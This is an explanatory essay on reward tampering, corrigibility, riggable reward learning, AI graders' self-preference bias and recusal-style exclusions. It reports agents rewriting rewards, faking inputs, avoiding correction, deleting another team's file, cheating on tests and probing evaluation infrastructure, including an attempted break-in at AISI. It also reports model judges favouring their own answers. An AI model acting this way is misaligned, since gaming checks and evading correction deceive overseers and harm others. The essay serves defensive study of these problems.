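The proposed remedy rewards the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. Changing the user's opinions then has no effect on the reward, but the recommender still gains by choosing posts that the user would like. A company could easily undo this by accident, for example by retraining the click model each month on recent clicks. Posts that changed the user's opinions could then change the retrained model's predictions, and therefore later rewards.

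A developer can use the test to decide where a system needs an exclusion. For each thing on a chain from the agent's actions to the reward, the developer asks whether changing it is part of the agent's job. A coding agent, for example, can raise its test score by changing the program or by changing the test files. Only changing the program is part of its job, so the developer should cut the chain through the test files and keep the one through the program.

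### The reward function and its inputs

*Agent Incentives* covers incentives in general. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses the same kind of diagram to study tampering with the reward function and with its inputs. The reward function is the program that turns information about the world into a number. An agent can tamper with it by rewriting its code or by interfering with the feedback that people use to update it.

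Input tampering means giving false information to an unaltered program. In one of their examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its satellite receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving. If someone did heat the Paris weather sensor, that was also input tampering, because Polymarket's rule for settling the bet stayed the same. Exploiting a loophole in a badly written reward function is a separate problem, which their defences don't address.

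They illustrate function tampering with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward is

*D* × (diamonds in the goal area) + *K* × (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants only diamonds, so *D* should be 1 and *K* should be −1, but the program starts with the two values swapped. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects both. The agent can also flip either value itself by stepping on a particular square. An ordinary agent sets both to 1 and collects everything.

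### Judging plans by the current reward function

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues trace one defence to a 2007 design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. They call it current-reward-function optimisation, and it has four steps:

1. Take the reward function as it is now.
2. Predict the future that each possible plan would lead to.
3. Score all of these futures with the current reward function, including those in which the agent has changed it.
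4. Carry out the first action of the best plan, then repeat the process with whatever reward function is in place.

An ordinary agent maximises the sum of *R*(*S*ₜ; *θ*ₜ), where *S*ₜ is the state of the world at a later time *t* and *θ*ₜ is the reward function's settings at that time. At time *k*, the redesigned agent maximises the sum of *R*(*S*ₜ; *θ*ₖ) instead. It can't gain by changing *θ* later because it scores all future states with the present settings.

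Suppose the grid has one diamond and two rocks. The table shows what three plans would earn in their final state.

| Plan | Reward by the settings at the end | Reward by the current settings |
|---|---|---|
| Collect both rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Set *D* to 1, then collect everything | 3 | 1 |
| Visit the user, then collect the diamond | 1 | −1 |

The ordinary agent tampers because tampering scores 3, the highest number in its column. The redesigned agent collects the rocks because the diamond would lose it a point under its current settings.

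As the last row shows, this agent may still avoid the user and continue to collect rocks if it predicts that a visit would lead it to collect the diamond later. It has no reason to rewrite its reward function, but it does have a reason to stop anyone else from correcting the function.

The developer can remove that reason by having the agent plan as if it would follow its current reward function to the end, whatever happens. Visiting the user then doesn't affect a plan's score, so the agent neither seeks nor avoids a visit. In the example, the user is on the short route, so the agent passes the user, receives the correction and collects the diamond as intended. If the user were in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would keep collecting rocks.

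An agent that guards its reward function also protects it from accidents, and making the agent indifferent to changes in the function removes that protection. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues think Q-learning may produce indifferent agents naturally, while some versions of a similar algorithm, SARSA, may produce agents that guard their reward functions.

Both designs assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise, an agent might rewrite its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

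### Rigging what the agent learns

Developers often don't know the right reward function in advance, so they have the agent learn it from people while it works. The agent may then be able to influence which function it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is easier to succeed at, so it earns a reward of 10, compared with 1 for medicine.

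If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father is certain to say "doctor", the child chooses the goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. In an unriggable process, nothing the agent does changes the reward function it learns on average. The child's process would be unriggable if each parent were equally likely to give either answer.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded for the other side's victory instead. Either way, white and black are equally likely to be the side whose victory is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. But the agent does best by switching and then losing on purpose, because losing is much easier than winning.

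Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger property. A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts that the agent can't change. The agent can then learn the function by asking questions, but can't change it by choosing what to ask. The child's question has this property if the parents are sure to give the same answer. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

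In their experiments, an agent on a small grid could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. When both parents would have told the agent to become a doctor, it learned not to ask them. While it remained undecided, the money counted for half its value to a banker, so the agent went straight to the money and received a reward of 4.9. It would have received −0.1 under the reward function its parents would have given it.

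Any learning process becomes uninfluenceable if the agent must use the reward function it would have learned under a fixed, harmless policy. The counterfactual oracle applies the same reasoning to forecasts instead of goals. For example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward function someone writes on a note an hour from now could write the note itself. If it must instead maximise what the person would have written had the agent never been turned on, forging the note doesn't help it. On the grid, the counterfactual agent went directly to the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

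This protection makes the agent harder to correct. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out that the agent might ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under the harmless policy. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so developers would have to settle much in advance.

An agent can also treat people's answers as evidence about a fixed goal. Such an agent has no reason to falsify the evidence, but it has a reason to collect more. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues warn that it might interrogate people forcefully to learn what they want. The agent also depends on its designers' assumptions about how people's answers relate to their wishes. It can't check those assumptions against the data because it never observes the wishes.

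### False inputs

An agent that can't gain by changing its reward function may still gain by feeding it false information. In another version of the grid, the reward function receives only the agent's view of four nearby squares. The agent can add fake diamonds to this view, like taping pictures to a camera lens.

One defence is to give the reward function the full history of the agent's actions and observations, so that it can withhold the reward from an agent that has used the pictures. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues show that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed set of rules would do the task reliably. But the function in their argument rewards only an agent that follows exactly those rules, and it would usually be easier to program the rules directly. This defence also can't prevent function tampering, because the original function can't penalise an agent that has already replaced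 it.

They also consider scoring the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its camera image. The agent can later remove the pictures, so it needs to keep track of the real diamonds to predict what it will see afterward. A reward based on those beliefs would not count the fakes. This works only if the scoring program interprets the beliefs correctly and the agent has no incentive to change how it forms them. The developer can remove that incentive as with the reward function, by having the agent judge plans with its current model of the world.

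### Dropping the reward along one path

Sometimes a developer can't prevent an agent from affecting something and can't say exactly how it should be. People's political opinions are an example, because a developer may have no business deciding which opinions a recommender should encourage. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose giving the agent no credit for reward that it gains through such a variable. They score an action *a* as

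E[*U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*₀))]

Here *Z* is the protected variable and *a*₀ is a default action. The agent receives credit for everything its action *a* would achieve if *Z* developed as it would have under *a*₀. This excludes less than removing the agent or the whole question would, because the action's other effects still count.

In one example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent could push the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. With the person's position protected, the agent scores the short path as if the person were still there, which makes it worthless, so the agent takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, including an accident caused by the agent, the agent does take the short path. In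 a version where the agent acted at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person by mistake and then took the short path.

The method was also tested on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the system showed them, and the best-performing systems periodically replaced the worst. Using the method to protect users' preferences reduced their drift, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. But the preferences still drifted, as they did even with random recommendations.

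Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the protected variable is unlikely to be harmed by accident. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call this property stability and know of no general way to prove it. For example, a recommender with no incentive to change a user's opinions can still radicalise them if the posts that interest them most happen to have that effect. The developer also has to estimate what would have happened under the default action, which generally requires a simulation or extra assumptions when the effects unfold over more than one step.

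Farquhar, Carey and Everitt show that several earlier defences are special cases of their method. For example, current-reward-function optimisation holds the reward function fixed when scoring a plan, and decoupled approval protects the process that produces the ratings.

### A missing arrow

All of these defences depend on a correct causal diagram. A developer who believes the test files are read-only will leave out the arrow from the agent to the files. But if the agent can find an administrator's password, the arrow belongs in the diagram and the proof no longer applies. Everitt, Carey and colleagues note that causal relationships often follow from how developers design a system, which makes the diagram easier to draw. But a diagram can't easily represent relationships that change over time, and it doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

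An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how hard it is to include every arrow in a diagram of a test. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the institute had misconfigured a hacking test, making it unsolvable. The model kept looking for ways to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt failed, but someone drawing the diagram would probably not have thought to include that service.

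### How often agents cheat

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues wrote in 2021 that agents then mostly lacked the ability to do serious tampering. Current agents are much more capable of it, and some cheat often. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). These estimates are rough. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%.

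Gray Swan's definition covers tampering, but also achieving a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent had to free up space in a cache that several teams shared, and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The deletion did free up the space, so the agent hadn't tampered with the reward function or its inputs. A path-specific objective could have denied the agent credit for space gained from other teams' files, but only if the developer had thought to protect them.

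Tampering also makes up a small share of what users report. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model labelled 217 as reward hacking, 87 as faking a metric and 45 as tampering with tests. One complaint can have several labels. Nobody has verified these reports, and users are more likely to notice a deleted file than a test an agent has quietly weakened.

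Cheating is more common in some cybersecurity tests. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of the successful attempts. The average success rate was 41.5%, or 26.1% excluding successes that involved cheating. Many models searched the web for published solutions, which doesn't change how their answers are scored. Telling models not to cheat and threatening them with failure reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more when told not to, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test infrastructure, which is closer to tampering.

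AISI found that every model it examined for cheating tried to cheat. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter a great deal. This fits the limits of the causal test, since two coding agents may have the same causal chain from test files to reward but have learned to respond to it very differently.

Blocking access can work well. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks where they could skip checks or alter the functions used to evaluate them. Simple security changes to the environment cut the rate of such exploits by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, without reducing success at the tasks, which implies a drop from about 6.5% to 0.8%. But it also found that models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder ones. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues expect a sufficiently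 capable agent to get around most barriers, so they want to remove the incentive as well.

Removing the incentive to tamper may not stop a model that has already learned to cheat, so developers need to remove it before training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. When told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even after seeing an AI reviewer reject the cheat, 34% cheated.

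## Courts, grant panels and AI graders: removing a judge with a stake

An agent that never tampers can still get an inflated score if its grader has a stake in the result. Courts and funding agencies have the same problem with human judges and reviewers, and they usually solve it by replacing the person with the stake. Developers use language models to grade other models' answers, and sometimes a model grades its own. Replacing a biased model helps only if the substitute doesn't share its bias.

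### When federal judges must step down

Section 455 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code requires federal judges to step down from any case in which their impartiality "might reasonably be questioned". It also lists specific conflicts that disqualify them, such as having worked on the case as a lawyer, having a close relative who is a party, or knowing that they have a financial interest in the case.

The financial category has no minimum, so a judge who owns even one share in a company can't hear its case. Kalshi's rule similarly bars traders with any influence at all. But a judge who holds the same share through a mutual fund can hear the case, unless the judge helps manage the fund. Judges can't avoid the rule by not checking, because they must keep track of their own investments and make a reasonable effort to learn about those of their spouse and any minor children at home.

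If a conflict falls only under the general test, the parties can agree to let the judge continue after the judge explains the problem on the record. They can't waive a listed conflict. But a judge who discovers an interest in one of the parties after spending substantial time on the case may sell the interest and stay on the case, as long as the outcome couldn't have affected the interest much.

### Caperton and the judge's own opinion

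Judges are usually the first to decide whether to recuse themselves. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009) shows how that can fail. A West Virginia jury had ordered the coal company Massey to pay Hugh Caperton and his companies $50 million. Before the appeal, Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, spent about $3 million to help the lawyer Brent Benjamin win a seat on the state's highest court, more than all of Benjamin's other supporters combined. Benjamin won by fewer than 50,000 votes, refused three times to recuse himself, and twice joined a 3-to-2 majority that threw out the verdict.

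Two of Benjamin's colleagues did step down before the second vote. One had been on holiday with Blankenship on the French Riviera, and the other had publicly criticised Blankenship's role in the election. Benjamin, by then acting chief justice, chose their replacements.

The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Benjamin should have stepped down too. It accepted that he had searched his motives and found nothing improper, but nobody else can check such a search, and a judge may misread their own motives. The Court therefore asked whether an average judge in his position would face a serious temptation, without deciding whether Benjamin was biased. It had used a similar test in 1927 to disqualify a village mayor who received extra pay for trying liquor cases, but only when he convicted. The Court admitted then that many mayors would not let $12 affect their judgment.

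Chief Justice John Roberts objected that a test based on the probability of bias gives judges too little guidance. That is a good reason to add a list of specific conflicts. A list is easier to apply, but section 455 has no category for a campaign donor with a pending appeal.

### Officials and grant reviewers

*Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (18 U.S.C. § 208) makes it a crime for executive branch officials to take part personally and substantially in a matter if they know that they, their spouse, their employer or certain other people have a financial interest in it. Prosecutors don't have to show that the official meant to profit. The Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016) limits the rule to matters with a "direct and predictable effect" on the interest.

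An official can ask whoever appointed them for a waiver in advance. The official must disclose the interest fully, and the appointer must conclude in writing that it is too small to affect the official's work. For members of advisory committees, the appointer can instead certify that the government's need for the person outweighs the conflict.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US agency that funds research, gives its grant reviewers a list of conflicts of interest, some with time limits. A reviewer has a conflict if a proposal involves someone they wrote a paper with in the last 48 months, or an institution that employed them or paid them an honorarium in the last 12. A proposal involving their PhD adviser or a PhD student they advised is always a conflict. A reviewer who notices a conflict must stop work immediately and contact the program officer, who decides how to proceed. NSF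 bars anyone with a financial interest in the outcome unless it grants a waiver, but treats personal ties only as possible grounds for disqualification.

| Person | Who decides | What excludes them | What can lift the exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal judge, general test | The judge, then a higher court | Reasonable doubt about impartiality | Disclosure and the parties' consent |
| Federal judge, listed conflict | The judge, then a higher court | A fact on the list | Sometimes selling the interest, never consent |
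| Executive official | The official, unless the appointer grants a waiver | A financial interest the official knows about | A written waiver or a general exemption |
| NSF reviewer | The program officer | A listed tie, or reasonable doubt about impartiality | A waiver from NSF |

None of these rules requires proof that the person intended to be unfair.

### When every judge has a conflict

Recusal normally depends on someone else being able to take over. In the 1970s Congress cancelled or reduced four annual pay rises for senior officials, including federal judges, and a group of judges sued. Every federal judge who could hear the case, including the Supreme Court justices, had a stake in the result.

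The Court heard it anyway in *United States v. Will* (1980). Under the rule of necessity, a judge with a personal interest must decide a case if nobody else can. *The Rule of Necessity* (Bayer, 2007) quotes a shorter version from a 1976 decision: "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified." The Court held that Congress had not meant section 455 to change this old rule. The judges won on only two of the four years.

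### Models that grade their own answers

Language models can grade thousands of answers far more cheaply than people can, so researchers use them as judges to compare other models, and developers use them to supply training rewards. A model judge may favour answers that it wrote (self-preference) or answers from other models in its family (related models from the same developer), even though it has no financial stake in them.

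Researchers had reported self-preference in AI judges by 2023. Many early studies compared the scores a judge gave its own answers with those it gave other models' answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) points out that this comparison can make an unbiased judge look biased, because a model that writes better answers should give itself higher scores. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead compares a judge's score for its own answer with a trusted score for the same answer.

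Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, also kept the answer fixed and changed the judge. They took 620 questions that US physicians had asked in their work and gave them to eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered every question. Each then ranked all eight answers, which appeared in random order without the models' names. For each answer, the measure was

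self-preference = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote it

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. The gap was largest for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places. The published figures imply that Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing ones, but its gap was only 0.97 places because the other judges also ranked its answers highest.

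Self-preference was weaker in longer tasks. When the same models played doctors talking to simulated patients, their self-preference averaged 0.53 to 0.62 places, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

These figures measure disagreement with other models, which may not be the same as error. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers when Ansari and colleagues reported their results, so a model could in principle be right about its own answers and the other seven wrong, though this is unlikely to be true of all eight. The two OpenAI judges had the largest self-preference, which matters especially for medicine because, according to a review the researchers cite, OpenAI's models are the most popular judges in medical AI benchmarking.

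### A good family or a biased judge

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied family ties using four older families of open models. One judge from each family compared pairs of answers from different families, and no judge saw an answer it had written. The four judges made 9,312 judgments in total, across 194 prompts, six pairs of families and two orders of presentation.

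The table shows each family's average share of support, where 0.5 means it won half its comparisons. The third column follows from the other published figures because each judge's support has to average 0.5.

| Family | From its own judge | Its own judge's support for other families | From the other families' judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.509 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 |
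| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.459 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 |

The Qwen and Yi judges each rated their own family's answers 7.6 percentage points higher than the other families' judges did. The average gap across the four families was 6.7 points. Comparing only how each judge rated its own family and the others would make the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge look fair, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

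Awuni and colleagues also had people label some of the pairs without knowing which model wrote what. Taking these labels into account did not reduce the family effect. An effect of 6.7 points could decide a ranking. In one snapshot of a public leaderboard, eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten were smaller than that.

Other studies mostly find the same bias, though not in every model. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark in several languages, most judges favoured a related model more than either people or unrelated judges did. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports smaller effects of 3.8 points for a Gemma judge and 2.6 for a Llama judge, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own family. *UDA* (2025) also found that some models underrate their own answers.

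### Bias or confusion

A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right, since models tend to find the questions they get wrong hard to grade. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. If the judge favors its own answer more than the substitute, that is evidence of self-preference.

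In a repeat of four earlier studies with 16 models, about half of the results lost statistical significance. On one set of everyday requests, a small Qwen model gave its own inferior answers an average of 37.6% of its vote, but only 4.9 percentage points of that was extra support for itself, and the rest was apparently confusion. A Gemma model gave its own inferior answers 43.5%, of which 22.9 points was extra support for itself.

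This criticism applies less to the strongest results in the medical study. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would place each at 4.5 on average, so it would appear to favour its own answers if they were weak. Random ranking might explain the smaller Qwen model's apparent preference of 0.32 places for its own answers, which the other judges ranked about seventh. It can't explain the results for Sol, whose answers the other judges already ranked close to the middle, or for Claude Opus 5, whose answers would have moved down.

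### Precise criteria don't remove it

A developer might hope to prevent bias by giving the judge precise yes-or-no criteria. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested criteria that a computer can check, such as whether an answer contains commas or a program passes a test. They asked models to judge whether each criterion was met and compared the verdicts with the facts.

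GPT-5 was the most accurate of 12 judges on programs, with 97% of its verdicts correct. But when a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass it when GPT-5 had written it as when an unrelated model had. Some of this gap exists because a strong programmer's remaining mistakes are harder to spot, but the ratio was still about 14 among the programs that were hardest to judge. Other models had much smaller ratios, and a few showed no self-preference.

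The same group tested more subjective criteria with HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of about 4 points out of 100, and a small Gemma model gave itself nearly 11. The Llama models showed no clear preference for themselves. The bias was stronger for criteria about communication than about accuracy. In a separate test, it was stronger when judges compared two answers side by side than when they checked each answer against a list.

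### Familiar text

Hiding the author's name, a common safeguard in human reviewing, does little to stop AI graders from favoring their own answers. When Ansari and colleagues revealed which model had written each answer, average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The models must be responding to something in the text, such as its style or the kind of evidence it uses.

Familiarity seems to partly explain the family effect. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to each judge. On average, judges assigned about twice as much probability to the words of related models as to those of unrelated models. Accounting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity caused the effect.

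A model can favor its own answer without trying to, because it may judge answers by the same standard it used to write its own. Asking it to check itself for bias would therefore have the same weakness as Benjamin's search of his motives, since the check might turn up only sincere reasons for preferring its own answer. A rule based on who wrote the answer avoids this problem.

### Conflicts that a replacement shares

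When a judge steps down over a shareholding, the replacement probably doesn't own the same shares. In *Should AI Learn When to Recuse Itself?*, the blogger elmerdata compares AI graders with NSF's reviewers and argues that a model's conflict may be different, because another copy of the model shares whatever caused it. A copy has the same parameters and the same standards for a good answer, so replacing the grader with a copy wouldn't remove a conflict that comes from either.

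Using a grader from another developer avoids a preference for one model's style, but not a preference that all the models share. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five older models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. On average, a model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than the other figures would predict, which could easily be chance. But all five preferred model-written text. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time.

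A third developer's model may be a reasonable judge if two models compete for a contract. But if a model competes with a human writer, every available model may favour the same side, in which case only people or an objective measure can replace the model judge.

A conflict of interest can also come from a decision's consequences. Elmerdata describes a hypothetical AI system that interviews job applicants and recommends whom to hire. If the job involves choosing AI suppliers, the recommendation may affect whether the company keeps using the system. If training has favoured answers that keep customers subscribed, every copy of the system will tend to give such answers, whether or not it wants anything.

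A competitor's model would not share that tendency, but its developer could gain if the first system lost the contract. In *Caperton*, the Supreme Court mentions a 1973 case in which it barred a board of optometrists from hearing charges against competing optometrists. A competitor's model is a suitable substitute grader for style or accuracy, but less suitable when the grade decides who wins the customer.

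### A model in charge of its own test

Besides grading its own evaluation, a model can write the questions, run the tests, repair the testing software and explain the results. In 1955 the Supreme Court overturned the convictions of two people whom the same judge had questioned in secret, charged and then tried. The judge had no money at stake, but according to *Caperton*, the Court thought it very difficult for a judge to set aside impressions from the secret session.

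A model with several jobs could affect its score through each of them. In the MONA experiments, the model that wrote its own tests learned to write easy ones. A model that repairs testing software could investigate bugs that lower its score more thoroughly than bugs that raise it. A reviewer who saw only the repairs would find every one correct and miss the bias, which would lie in the bugs the model never looked for.

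If a model's own grades become its training reward, small biases can build up. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, in which a model learns to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task better. An answer in the model's own style gets a slightly higher grade, training makes that style more common, and the next round starts with the more biased model.

Elmerdata recommends separating the jobs, as NSF does by having reviewers advise and a program officer make the funding recommendation. One system would conduct the interview and a second would assess the transcript independently. A person would review serious disagreements, and a named manager would sign the decision and give reasons that the applicant could challenge. For an evaluation, a developer could have a model from one family write the questions and a model from another grade the answers, with people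 checking a random sample of results for missed bugs. The second system should come from a different family because two models from the same family may make the same mistakes.

### What outside judges cost

Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from several model families. On a panel of eight with equal votes, Sol's self-preference of 2.94 places would shift the average rank of its own answers by only about 0.37 places. The developer can remove that shift by excluding Sol's vote when ranking Sol's answers, and can also exclude its sibling's vote.

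Partial exclusion works less well with scores than with ranks, because some judges are stricter than others. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers, so it must have been strict with everyone. Excluding Terra only from judging its own answers would raise their average score, while its low marks would still lower its competitors' averages. To avoid this, the developer would have to adjust for each judge's strictness or compare ranks.

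A mixed panel can still be biased or inaccurate. When Pombal and colleagues combined the verdicts of judges from five families, self-preference fell but did not disappear. The quality of the judges mattered more than their variety. In the programming test, replacing GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have reduced accuracy only from 97% to 95%, but replacing it with a large Qwen model would have reduced accuracy to 65%.

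Someone also has to choose the panel. The Supreme Court compared Blankenship's spending to choosing the judge in his own case, and a developer that picks the graders for its own model does this literally. Awuni and colleagues calculated that varying the model families on the panel changed 18.5% of results, compared with a balanced panel. A developer could publish the panel before seeing any grades, or let an outside body choose it.

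Outside graders also need access to the work. A company may not want to send an unreleased model's answers to a competitor, and some material can't go to an outside model. NSF, for example, forbids its reviewers from uploading any part of a proposal to an AI tool it hasn't approved.

Human graders don't share the models' preference for model-written text, but they are slow and often disagree. The medical study collected 13,760 judgments from models before its physicians had finished their review. Awuni and colleagues gave 400 pairs to human annotators and kept the labels of two, who agreed on only 266 pairs. Human graders can also have ordinary conflicts of interest, such as working for the model's developer, and a list like NSF's would exclude those graders.

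When a computer can check the answer, the developer doesn't need a judge. Running a program's tests costs less than asking GPT-5 whether the program would pass them, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the program. For other work, a mixed panel can grade everything while people grade a random sample to measure the panel's errors.

### Necessity for models

For some tasks, no outside judge may be good enough. Pombal and colleagues worry especially about tasks that only one system can both do and evaluate. A developer could then follow the courts and let the conflicted model grade, while disclosing the conflict and publishing the model's reasons so that people can check them.

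Another option is to measure the model's self-preference and subtract it, but a correction from one task may be wrong for another. Sol's self-preference was 2.94 places on single questions but averaged only 0.89 in conversations with patients. Applying the 2.94-place correction to the conversations would replace a bias in Sol's favour with a larger one against it.

The rule of necessity lets a judge with a stake hear a case only when nobody else can. A developer who has outside graders available should use them, even if they are slower or more expensive.

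## How exclusions can be enforced and audited

It is usually easy to find out which model wrote an answer, but harder to find out which events a model can influence, because that depends on its tools, its other work and who reads its output. Suppose a port uses an AI agent to schedule incoming ships, and the agent's developer also trains it on daily forecasts, including whether more than ten ships will be waiting outside the port on Friday. The agent can change the answer by changing the schedule, so the developer should exclude that question from the agent's score.

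### A register of conflicts

Asking the agent whether it has a conflict is the weakest available control, according to elmerdata, because it relies on the agent's honesty exactly where people doubt it. The agent could also declare a conflict to escape a hard question, or might hide one to stay on a question whose outcome it can rig. Elmerdata's alternative is a conflict registry, which flags whole classes of decisions before anyone runs the model.

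Each class of exclusion should depend on a fact that staff can look up without asking the model. Tool permissions show whether the agent can edit a resolution source, a customer list shows whether it works for an organisation that decides the outcome, and account records show whether it has a bet on the event. The port question belongs to the second class. A question about Friday's rainfall belongs to none of them, unless the agent has access to the rain gauge.

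Some closely related questions need not be excluded. Boeken and colleagues call an outcome forecast-invariant if the forecast has no further effect on it once a particular action is fixed. If the port's staff have already settled Friday's schedule and the agent can't alter it, the queue under that schedule may be forecast-invariant, as long as the ships' captains don't react to the forecast.

The developer should fix the classes before drawing any questions, and shouldn't let the agent write its own. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models recent research papers and had them propose and rank small experiments. For each experiment, the model set a threshold for the result and forecast whether the result would pass it. A separate agent then attempted every experiment, so the ranking couldn't determine which forecasts were scored. Kanke also deleted the submitted results and reran each evaluation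 on a machine that the separate agent had never used.

These precautions protected the results but let the models choose the thresholds. Four proposals tested the same idea about one paper, and reviewers read all four results as supporting it. Three had set the threshold at 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed. Kanke was evaluating the models, not training them on their forecasts, but a model trained that way could learn to choose thresholds that made the result obvious.

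### What an excluded event should score

If the developer records a score of 0 for every excluded question, an agent can raise its expected score by getting itself excluded, perhaps by requesting access to the schedule just before the forecast is due. An honest forecaster expects a score of −*p*(1 − *p*) on an event with probability *p*, so the gain from exclusion is largest at even odds, where it is 0.25.

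Lowering the score for exclusion creates the opposite problem. The table shows what an honest forecaster would gain from exclusion at three possible scores. (The calculations here are original, not taken from a published source.)

| True probability | Expected score if honest | Gain if exclusion scores 0 | Gain if it scores −0.1 | Gain if it scores −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 |
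| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.16 | 0.06 | −0.09 |
| 0.95 | −0.0475 | 0.0475 | −0.0525 | −0.2025 |

If each excluded question gets a fixed score of −0.1, the agent gains from exclusion when the event's probability, *p*, is between about 11% and 89%, and loses otherwise. At −0.25 it never gains, but it has a reason to hide its conflicts on easy questions. No fixed score works for every question because the neutral score, −*p*(1 − *p*), depends on how uncertain the event is. Leaving excluded questions out of the average doesn't help either, because that is equivalent to giving each one the agent's average score on the rest. The agent still gains by being excluded from questions that are harder than its average.

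If staff decide the exclusion in advance and the agent cannot change it, the constant doesn't affect the agent's incentives. It can still distort comparisons between agents with different exclusions. Random exclusion is also outside the agent's control, but the agent still has an incentive to steer the events that count. Erasure removes that incentive by scoring only the answers it hides.

Neither method covers a conflict that arises after the agent has made its forecast, such as when the port then gives it control of the schedule. The developer then needs a replacement score that reflects the question's difficulty, and could use the score of a reference forecaster that can't affect the event. If the reference correctly forecasts 0.8, its expected score is −0.16, the same as the agent's would have been.

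However, this gives the agent a stake in the reference being right. The agent could raise the reference's expected score from −0.16 to −0.04 by making the event certain. The developer can avoid this by calculating the replacement score from the reference's forecast *r* alone, as −*r*(1 − *r*). With a forecast of 0.8, the agent gets −0.16 whether or not the event happens. The replacement score still depends on the reference's accuracy. If the reference's forecast is 0.7 when the true probability is 0.8, the agent gets −0.21, which is 0.05 less than it would expect from forecasting accurately itself.

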